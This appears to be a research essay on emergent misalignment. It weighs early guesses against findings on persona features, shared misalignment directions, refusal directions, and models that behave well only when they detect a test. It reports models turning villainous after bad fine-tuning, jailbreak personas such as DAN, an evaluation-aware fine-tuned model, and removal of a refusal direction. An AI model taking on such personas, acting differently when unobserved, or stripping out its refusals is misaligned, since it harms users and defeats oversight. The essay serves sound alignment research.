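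They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. They then ranked all 2.1 million entries by the size of the increase and took the top 1,000 as candidates.

An entry can become more active without causing misalignment, so the researchers next tried steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o while it answered the test questions. For the more promising ones, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these directions from the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned.

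The researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate each of the ten. The entry with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text, it responds mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a persona to play. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this entry, the model answered like a comically evil character, so they named the entry the "toxic persona". Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm to varying degrees. One of these responds to satirical bad advice and another to descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The last three respond to fiction or first-person narration.

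Activation of the toxic persona perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of fine-tunes. Wang and colleagues proposed that misaligned personas form in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them because they make those answers more probable. They called this explanation plausible, which seems about the right level of confidence for evidence from steering.

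Wang and colleagues also found evidence for a persona without using a sparse autoencoder. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona", or named AntiGPT or DAN, the same character Nardo had discussed two years earlier. A general shift from good to bad does not obviously explain why a named character would appear. However, written reasoning does not always reflect what produces an answer, and a model in any kind of bad state might use a familiar label.

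### What happened to post-training reversal

The best test of Fraser's and Shear's guess is the experiment on the helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had far fewer prohibitions to invert because OpenAI had removed examples of refusals from its training data. Training on bad advice misaligned this version about as much as the ordinary one.

The o3-mini experiments gave stronger evidence against the guess. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in a few areas, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is still the opposite of what we would expect if the effect came from inverting safety rules.

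Neither experiment completely rules out reversal. A helpful-only model still learned to be useful in post-training, and wrong advice can fairly be called the opposite of useful advice. A defender of the guess could say that the model inverted its helpfulness. That is harder to argue after Evans's talk, where he reported that emergent misalignment also appears in models before any training on human preferences, the stage where a model learns from people's judgments which answers are better. Models at that stage have little to invert, although some have already learned to imitate examples of good answers.

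Wang and colleagues' search could have missed evidence for this guess because they ranked dictionary entries by how much their activation had *increased*. If fine-tuning works partly by weakening something that post-training had taught, the weakened entries would not have been on their list.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four openly available models, comparing each misaligned fine-tune with a harmless one from the same subject area. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active. Features for refusal, safety guidance, empathetic language and the identity of an assistant became less active, and strengthening some of these made misaligned models behave better. Post-training therefore seems relevant, because part of what it teaches weakens. But a weaker assistant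 identity is not the change Fraser and Shear proposed, which was that each of the assistant's rules flips.

### The direction that separate models share

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method on small open models at about the same time as OpenAI's team was working. They found a direction *v* by the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction, here between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding *v* to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing *v* from many misaligned models made them more aligned, even though they had learned from different bad data. When the researchers applied the method to specific kinds of misalignment alone, it gave a separate direction for each.

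Later work has found similar overlap. Nadaf compared independently trained misaligned models and measured a similarity of 0.90 between their directions, against 0.11 for a baseline. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the models also share the parts that write to the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of one small model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how strongly each head pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

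Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers barely helped in the medical copy and did not help in the other two. The test used only nine questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but replacing the top five heads helped much more than replacing random ones in the financial and sports copies.

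Any of the guesses in Thezvi's post could explain a shared direction, not only Yudkowsky's central vector. Each guess relied on something that existed before the fine-tuning, such as rules from post-training, a stock of villains from pretraining, or a general representation of norm-breaking. The copies all started from the same model, so they would all share it. The result counts against the idea that each dataset misaligns a model in its own unrelated way, but nobody quoted in the post had proposed that.

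Nadaf extracted the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which is good evidence that they already existed. But the model had already been through post-training, so he leaves open which stage created them. There is also some dispute about how stable such signatures are, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for them.

### A central representation or a character?

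The steering experiments don't distinguish Yudkowsky's guess from Roon's, because both predict that steering one direction can cause broad misalignment. If a model has a general representation of good and bad, villains will be at the bad end of it, and if a model has a representation of villains, activating that representation will make the model worse in many ways at once.

Comparing different kinds of bad data is a better test. If the change were along a single scale from good to bad, different bad datasets should move a model by different amounts but in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the type of change also varied. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active entry for sarcasm in fiction and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had a more active entry for understatement and were less likely to recommend crimes. Answers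 from models trained on insecure code referred more often to control and violations of privacy. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm entries produced factual errors.

Vetter and colleagues saw something similar in Google's Gemma 2. Its three strongest features each produced a different kind of misalignment on the same question: one made the model demand worship, another made it lecture about gender roles, and the third made it use the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. This variety fits several distinct characters better than a single scale. But there could still be a single underlying scale, with narrower features adding the variety, and Soligo and colleagues' combination of general and specific directions suggests this arrangement.

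Janus suggested in February that the effect should depend on what the model groups with insecure code. This offers another way to tell the accounts apart, though Janus did not propose it for that purpose. The model might start making honest mistakes in its arguments if the flaws look accidental, but its arguments might become hostile if the flaws look deliberate. A character account readily predicts this difference, because careless and malicious people write differently. An account based on a central representation of good and bad predicts it only if that representation already reflects intent, which brings the account close to describing a person.

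The evidence from pretraining is mixed on Roon's guess. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models that differed in how their pretraining text treated AI and alignment. Fine-tuning on bad data misaligned all four, and none of the pretraining conditions consistently prevented this. So the misaligned character probably does not come mainly from stories about dangerous AI. It could still come from other text. The passages that most activate the "toxic persona" feature OpenAI found include wartime airmen's jokes about their attacks and a list of sexist remarks.

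To find where the harmful features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably produce broad misalignment, but misalignment did appear when a language model first turned the same material into questions and answers. One explanation is that the model has to produce the bad material as its own answers before the assistant takes on the villainous character. The artificial phrasing may also be responsible, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

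### How much of the match comes from the method

Yudkowsky and Thezvi both wrote about a "vector" in their guesses, and both teams found one. The match is less impressive than it looks, because both teams were searching for directions, the refusal direction had been public since 2024, and the word "vector" was already common. If emergent misalignment depended on some computation that no direction captures, neither team would have found it with the method they used.

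The subtraction that Soligo and colleagues used always gives a single vector, however many causes there are. Suppose that fine-tuning had made *k* unrelated changes, each responsible for an equal share of the misaligned answers. Each change shifts the activations by its own vector *uᵢ*, and these vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. The subtraction then gives their average:

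*v* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₖ*) / *k*

Adding a large multiple of *v* would activate each cause a little, and could look just like one general cause of misalignment. But only 1/√*k* of the length of each *uᵢ* lies along *v*, so with ten causes, removing *v* would leave each shift with about 95% of its length, and misalignment should hardly change. Removing *v* did reduce misalignment, including in other models, which is much better evidence for a shared cause than the existence of the direction or the effect of adding it.

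Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, so some similarity between the directions was likely from the start. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias, and that a direction calculated this way may also reflect content or style.

A sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries tends instead to split a broad concept into many narrow ones, so a general scale of good and bad might show up as ten related features for villains and sarcasm. Wang and colleagues found that their top features were more similar to one another than random features were, though not identical. Because averaging tends to produce something like Yudkowsky's guess and a sparse autoencoder something like Roon's, neither method is a neutral test between the two.

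Wang and colleagues also trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form at that stage. Any feature they found would therefore be a feature of pretraining text, which favoured Roon's guess whether or not it was true.

The labels also involve judgment. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model by hand, from lists in which most features had no apparent connection with alignment. Following earlier work, they prioritised descriptions such as uncensored personas, manipulation and mockery. Only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment under steering.

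As a useful check, they also report results for 50 random features from the same lists in three of the models. These features' best coherent misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by hand. So features with persona-like labels matter much more than others that fine-tuning also changed. Wang and colleagues ran a different check, ranking the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona and three of the sarcasm features still came in the top 100. The method did not guarantee the result of either check.

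### The guesses against the findings

| Guess | What it ruled out | Most relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of rules from post-training (Fraser, Shear) | The same effect in models that never learned the rules | Helpful-only models tested by Wang and colleagues | Contradicted for safety rules, doubtful for others |
| One central representation of good and bad (Yudkowsky) | Separate systems for secure code and for ethics | Soligo and colleagues' shared direction | Not separated from the character account |
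| A character from pretraining (Roon) | A persona that post-training created from nothing | The toxic persona, and similar features found by Vetter and colleagues | Supported, but not separated from a central representation |
| The Waluigi effect (Gwern) | Bad behaviour being as easy to reach without the good training | Persona features and helpful-only models | Character part supported, inversion part contradicted for safety training |
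| General opposition to norms (Thezvi) | A reversal limited to explicit prohibitions | Features for satirical bad advice and for the opposite of common sense | Not separated from the two accounts above it that survive |

Thezvi's guess may deserve more credit than this. He expected a range of villains where others expected one persona, and OpenAI's researchers found several misaligned personas, some of which mainly say whatever is most obviously wrong. But he had already read the models' cartoonishly evil answers, so "cartoon villains" partly describes the behaviour he was trying to explain. He also contrasted his guess with the idea of a particular persona, and a single toxic persona had the strongest effect.

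Roon's guess has the best mark in the table but is also one of the vaguest. He didn't name a type of character or say how narrow training would select one, and he offered the guess to explain why the result didn't surprise him. It would have fitted a sarcastic, criminal or incompetent persona equally well. Yudkowsky was more specific. He named a single representation and said that secure code was part of it, so evidence of separate representations would have clearly counted against him.

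## How many other mechanisms would have fitted the same behaviour?

The results of the 2025 experiments fit both Yudkowsky's guess and Roon's. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which of two or more theories is right. Here the evidence is what a model writes, and the theories differ about the computation that produced it.

Nobody can count the mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour in a model the size of GPT-4o, but researchers can at least fully analyse two such mechanisms in very small networks.

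### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

During training, the networks came to represent the numbers as points on circles. With *p* numbers in all, the number *a* becomes the point

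*E*ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

Here *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. On an ordinary clock, *k* = 1 and each step is 30°.

One network used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so the answer is 1. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and its attention heads make this possible.

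Another network, whose attention was fixed, used the Pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

(*E*ₐ + *E*_b)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which means finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. It can do this with absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily, without multiplying the inputs.

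Each network gives every candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

Clock: *Q* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: *Q* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the same for every candidate, so it changes the size of the scores but not which candidate scores highest, unless it is zero. The sums 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, and the Clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both. The Pizza formula gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. For 1 + 7 the midpoint is exactly at the centre, so every answer scores zero. The trained networks largely avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums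 right, and with three it got 91.4%.

An observer can tell the two algorithms apart by recording the network's scores as well as its answers, but not from the answers alone. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided this by how much it varied across all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Calculating it does not require looking inside the network.

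The number of rival mechanisms depends on how much of the behaviour people record. It also depends on whether anyone has thought of the rivals, because people have little reason to sort the scores by *a* − *b* until they imagine an algorithm in which that difference matters. Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock algorithm in a similar network. Someone who knew this and predicted the same algorithm for the network with fixed attention could have got its answers right and still been wrong about the mechanism.

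Whether they would have been wrong depends on how detailed the prediction is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining several groups leaves only one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. A prediction at this level would have been right about both networks, but it would not deserve credit for the details on which they differ.

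### Incompatible explanations of one network

Mechanistic findings rest on interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these leave only one possible explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. Such a network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which ones to keep.

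Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that agreed with the whole network on every input. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, each assigning different logical operations to the same neurons.

The opposite strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these have different intermediate steps. To test for a match, researchers set an intermediate step in the algorithm to the value it would have had on another input, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues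 tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one location.

We can't infer from these toy results how many explanations would pass the tests applied to persona features. "Exclusive or" has four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can receive far more inputs, which gives researchers more ways to rule out explanations, but it also has far more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them. The paper also questions whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough.

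That standard is reasonable for engineering, but it is a problem when people claim foresight, because they treat the published mechanism as the correct answer. If two incompatible explanations would both have met the standard, someone who guessed the published one may not have understood the model any better than someone who guessed the other.

### Models that behave well only when tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a case where no amount of care in reading the test results would help. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model behaves in every possible situation, and let *P*_θ be the distribution of test results if θ is true. Suppose that a second hypothesis θ′ gives exactly the same distribution:

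*P*_θ = *P*_θ′

The likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever the results, so the test does not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. In the case that matters for safety, θ is that the model is aligned everywhere, and θ′ is that it behaves well when it detects signs of a test and differently otherwise.

The mathematics is simple, and the argument's strength depends mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that testing is finite, that testers see only behaviour, that the model can detect and act on something correlated with testing, and that some possible models would do so. Santos-Grueiro counts any such correlation as "evaluation awareness", but a model that relied on a weak sign would sometimes miss it and misbehave during the test. The two hypotheses are indistinguishable only if the sign works throughout testing.

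To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when a prompt signalled explicitly that it was an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. This example is less worrying than the theory, because a slightly broader behavioural test revealed the difference. For any finite test, some other conditional model could still pass, but the argument gives no estimate of how probable such a model is. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that behavioural tests can find real failures.

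A model might behave worse outside a test because it learned habits too closely tied to the test's format, or because it pursues different aims when it detects no test. These mechanisms are very different, but both produce the same behaviour within the test.

### Six explanations of emergent misalignment

Emergently misaligned models misbehave openly, so the difficulty is choosing between explanations of their behaviour, of which there were at least six by 2026. Nadaf proposes that a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, represents what kind of person is speaking, and that bad data pushes the model along them. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

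Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise two more mechanisms in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Minegishi and colleagues argue that the training examples lie close to harmful features in the model's activation space, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. Orgad and colleagues argue that fine-tuning releases harmful capabilities that the weights already held in compressed form. Zhang and colleagues also discuss the possibility that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training. Their own work concerns a sixth idea, that bad behaviour spreads to a new question when the model represents that question similarly to the training prompts.

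All six mechanisms can explain why training on bad examples leads to harmful answers elsewhere. For each one, the table gives a more specific behaviour that it shares with a rival and an observation that would help to tell the two apart. The test for persona collapse comes from Costa and Vicente, and the others are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Explanation | Behaviour it shares with a rival | Observation that would separate it |
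|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace | Villainous answers, which released capabilities could also produce | Blocking the subspace prevents broad misalignment, though the model still learns the narrow task |
| Persona collapse | Inconsistent answers, which forgetting could also produce | Misalignment disappears if training also preserves the ability to play many characters |
| Geometric overlap | Spread to unrelated subjects, which a persona could also produce | Angles between features before training predict which harms appear, even in combinations that suit no character |
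| Released capabilities | Many kinds of harm at once, which a persona could also produce | Deleting the weights for harmful content beforehand prevents the harm but not the villainous tone |
| Forgetting | Loss of good behaviour, which persona collapse could also produce | The model goes back to answering as it did before safety training |
| Prompt overlap | Misalignment on only some questions, which a weakly active persona could also produce | Changing the format of the training data changes the misalignment, though the content stays the same |

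Nadaf came close to running the test in the first row. He gave a model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and defined the subspace from the differences in activations. Fine-tuning on bad data normally produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

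Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so any explanation in which broad misalignment follows from learning the narrow task would predict that the misalignment would disappear too. Nadaf acknowledges this problem. He also found that removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the model's misalignment. The model may have had other ways of producing misaligned answers by then, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

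Costa and Vicente looked for damage that a change of character would not cause. A model that has only swapped its usual character for a villain should still be able to play other characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code.

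They also examined activations in another model, Qwen3, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ measure how much the characters' representations vary along each independent direction, so PR is roughly the number of directions in use. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave PR unchanged. In the final layer, PR fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. This is only weak evidence of collapse, because the difference was about half a point when averaged over all 94 layers, and each condition had a single training run. Costa and Vicente say that collapse and a shift towards a darker character can happen together, and that the toxic-persona feature could reflect either.

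The helpful-only experiments are already evidence that forgetting safety training doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues compared models question by question. If fine-tuning only undid post-training, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the original pretrained model. On their two larger question sets, the correlation between the two models' scores averaged about 0.3, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation between questions in the other's.

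*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an objection to forgetting as an explanation of emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models. Bad examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, and they do so without changing the model's weights, so nothing has been overwritten. This refutes the forgetting explanation only if misalignment from prompts and misalignment from fine-tuning have the same cause, and there is evidence that they do not.

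That evidence comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations *before* harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a related comparison, models that saw eight bad examples in the prompt did not show this pattern, with an average correlation of +0.43. Models instructed to be evil averaged −0.08, although individual models varied widely.

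Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. They make a good case against a complete switch, but a persona could still become active more easily on questions that resemble the training data. Prompt overlap predicts where misalignment will appear but not what produces it, so it is compatible with most of the other explanations. The correlation also looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. Distance poorly predicted what happened when they reworded questions without changing their meaning.

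The effect of changing the training data's format counted more strongly against a simple persona account. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example, the content was just as bad, so on that account it should have suggested much the same sort of author. Across the datasets they reformatted, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether misaligned models share a mechanism at all. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model increased it to 15.28%. Nadaf, by contrast, found nearly the same direction in three independently trained models. The difference in training data helps reconcile these results. All three of Nadaf's models were trained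 on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice. Perhaps bad advice and insecure code work through partly different mechanisms. If so, someone who claims to have anticipated the mechanism would have to say which one they mean.

Other disagreements may be about the level of description, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shift towards a toxic persona could also be described as a higher probability for bad words learned in pretraining. Overlapping features might likewise be how a network implements a persona. Treating these as six separate candidates and giving each a sixth of the probability would therefore be a mistake.

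More detailed records of behaviour would help to eliminate some of these mechanisms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Explanations that fit the overall rate equally well might not fit the breakdown by kind. But behaviour can be less informative than the internals. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code, insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than educational code, although the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment than the first step on educational code did.

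### Hypotheses that could hardly fail

Some hypotheses fit a result because they would have fitted almost anything. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) criticised the use of good fits as evidence for quantitative theories with adjustable numbers. It argued that a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely other results were. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* says that a fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Kepler's work meets this standard because it was clear how his theory constrained the observations.

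People can adjust what the words of a verbal hypothesis cover, even though it has no adjustable numbers. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results that seem equally likely. A hypothesis that allows nine of them, with equal probability, gives each a probability of 1/9, so observing one of the nine makes it look only about 1.1 times better than having no hypothesis. A hypothesis that allows two gives each a probability of 1/2, so observing one of them makes it look five times better.

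It is hard to tell how firmly data on emergent misalignment rule out a hypothesis. Li and colleagues compared their judge model's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6, so a hypothesis that rules out small changes in misalignment is hard to refute. The clearest evidence against a hypothesis would be a large departure from its predictions, such as a model that stays entirely normal outside its training topic.

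One forum commenter wrote that emergent misalignment was the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, and were confident only that developers would not get the model they wanted. This view ruled out models reliably generalising as intended, and it was a good reason for caution. The commenter did not claim to have foreseen this particular form of misbehaviour, and thought the lesson was that people are bad at predicting how models generalise.

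But this expectation rules out very few possible results of the insecure-code experiment. A model that praised dictators would fit it, and so would one that refused to write any code or developed an incomprehensible moral principle. Even a model that stayed normal in this experiment would not have refuted it, since the strangeness could have appeared in the next one. The commenter's examples of what a model might come to care about were mostly alien goals. Another commenter replied that the misaligned models were surprising because they behaved like familiar villains.

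Thezvi credits Fraser with an earlier prediction that changing some preferences disturbs others unpredictably. This is better than the forum comment because it rules out a definite and plausible result, that fine-tuning changes one preference and leaves the rest alone. Teortaxes had expected something closer to that result, so Fraser deserves some credit for expecting the effect to spread. But "unpredictably" leaves the direction open, so a model that became unusually kind or lost its sense of humour would have confirmed the prediction just as well. The prediction also doesn't identify the mechanism, since all six explanations are compatible with linked preferences.

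Fraser's later guess about reversed rules has fared worse against the evidence than his vaguer prediction, but it was the more useful hypothesis. The vaguer prediction held up largely because there were fewer ways for it to be wrong. Counting only successes would therefore credit him for the less useful of the two.

The suggestion that the 2024 paper on the refusal direction anticipated emergent misalignment has a better defence than either of these. The paper had shown that one direction can control a behaviour across many subjects. This made it more plausible that a small change inside a model could have broad effects, and a reader could reasonably have thought it more likely that a single direction controls misalignment too. That idea could have turned out wrong, because researchers might have found no direction whose removal made misaligned models behave better.

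The most natural prediction from the paper is that bad training would weaken refusal, but the insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. Counting the paper as a success requires replacing that prediction with the looser claim that *some* direction would be involved. This claim applies equally to sarcasm, flattery or any other trait that a direction might control.

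## What happens to the credit when the mechanistic finding is revised?

Judging whether someone anticipated a mechanism requires a settled account of it, and researchers often revise their accounts. For example, several groups have revised or narrowed the 2024 finding about the refusal direction. People also described safety training as "shallow" before that finding appeared. *An Emergent Mirage*, for instance, describes a 2023 hypothesis that alignment training mostly teaches a model which formats to answer in.

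Suppose a researcher said in 2023 that safety training is shallow, and now claims to have anticipated a finding from interpretability research. The credit they deserve depends on when we check and how we word the finding.

### One direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, at every layer and at several positions in the text. They then tested the resulting directions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones too, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

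These tests show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one, because the procedure always picks exactly one per model. They also don't establish what the direction stands for. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so comparing harmful requests with harmless ones can't separate refusing from recognising harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and described their paper as more an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction.

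In the same month, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gave "shallow" a precise meaning. Safety training is shallow in this sense if it mainly changes an answer's first few tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. This doesn't depend on how many directions control refusal, because one direction or hundreds could be involved whether the change affects the first few tokens or all of them. In June 2024, the researcher could therefore have claimed credit for predicting two quite different findings with the word "shallow".

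### Several directions, and a separate one for harm

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of all the directions

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive

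The *bᵢ* are perpendicular to one another, and *n* is the dimension of the cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension increased.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers. They adopted a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one does not change the other's strength in the activations of any layer examined. Several directions passed, and intervening on more of them together had a larger effect. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but they had optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

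In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the refusal direction represents. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the standard markers that precede a chat model's answer. The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, in which they accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but after the markers they resembled those for other accepted requests. Activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and those for other refused requests after the markers.

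Zhao and colleagues then tested this causally. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". A single direction for both harm and refusal could not explain these opposite answers to the same question.

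Earlier work had partly anticipated this revision. Arditi and colleagues had cited two papers claiming that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a well-read researcher could have doubted in June 2024 that the two representations were the same.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including requests for help with crime, questions that assume the model has a body, and questions too incomplete to answer.

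They compared the refusal directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 66° to 53°, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the refusal directions have a lot in common, but they are clearly not the same.

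Adding any of the 11 directions had similar effects on how often a model refused. Without steering, each model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones in the test set. Steering Google's Gemma 2 along any of the directions raised both rates to above 90%. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the researchers chose steering strengths that reached a refusal rate of at least 90% on harmful requests. An exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left the model Qwen refusing 50% of harmful requests, the same as without steering.

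Removing directions revealed more differences. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusal rates for the non-safety categories stayed at roughly 30% to 50%. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect. They also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to the categories, and others specific to a subject or a style of refusing. They describe the simple effect of steering and the more complex set of features as "different levels of the same phenomenon".

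### What "shallow" would have earned

The table scores two more precise statements that the researcher might have meant by "shallow".

| Finding | "One direction controls refusal" | "Refusal is separate from the representation of harm" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024: one direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Right | Undecided |
| 2025: cones (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Right that one is enough, wrong if it means only one | Undecided |
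| July 2025: separate harm direction (Zhao and colleagues) | Unchanged | Right in the three models tested |
| February 2026: 11 categories (Joad and colleagues) | Right about most steering, wrong about how models represent refusal | Unchanged |

The first statement lost credit over time and the second gained it. The definition based on the first few tokens was unaffected, because none of the three later papers tested it.

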